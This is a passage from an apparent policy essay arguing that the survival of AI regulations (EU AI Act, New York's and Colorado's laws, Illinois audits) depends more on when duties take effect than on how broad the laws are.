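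However, this bargaining left the duties on the most capable models almost unchanged, and some protections were strengthened. The Omnibus added a ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, which even critics of the package such as The Good Lobby praised. It also gave the AI Office power to inspect business premises when investigating AI systems it supervises.

The governor's veto threat led the sponsors of New York's act to drop its release ban and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. The act had no hiring or copyright rules that they could have given up instead.

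Supporters of general laws reply that a standalone safety statute is easier to repeal or preempt. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace the main duties of all three state frontier acts with one clause, because they cover the same few subjects. A general law should have more defenders, since job applicants, tenants and patients all benefit from it. But Colorado's law benefited all of these groups and still didn't last until its start date. General state laws also face federal opposition. CSIS describes a task force created by a December 2025 executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU Act faces no such threat, but only because no government above the EU could preempt it.

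The outcomes in these cases fit the timing of the requirements better than the breadth of the laws. Lawmakers rewrote New York's act, replaced Colorado's and postponed the EU's high-risk duties before any of them applied. The EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, and its bans for longer, and both survived. One possible reason is that a company that has already hired staff and changed its procedures to comply has less to gain from a repeal. Another is that the model duties bind far fewer companies, so fewer had a reason to lobby against them.

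If timing does matter, a legislator who wants a shutdown clause to last should make it apply soon after the act passes. This is easier for a shutdown clause than for a robustness requirement, because it doesn't have to wait for a technical standard. Illinois, by contrast, has delayed its audits until 2028, so opponents still have a year to get the requirement removed.
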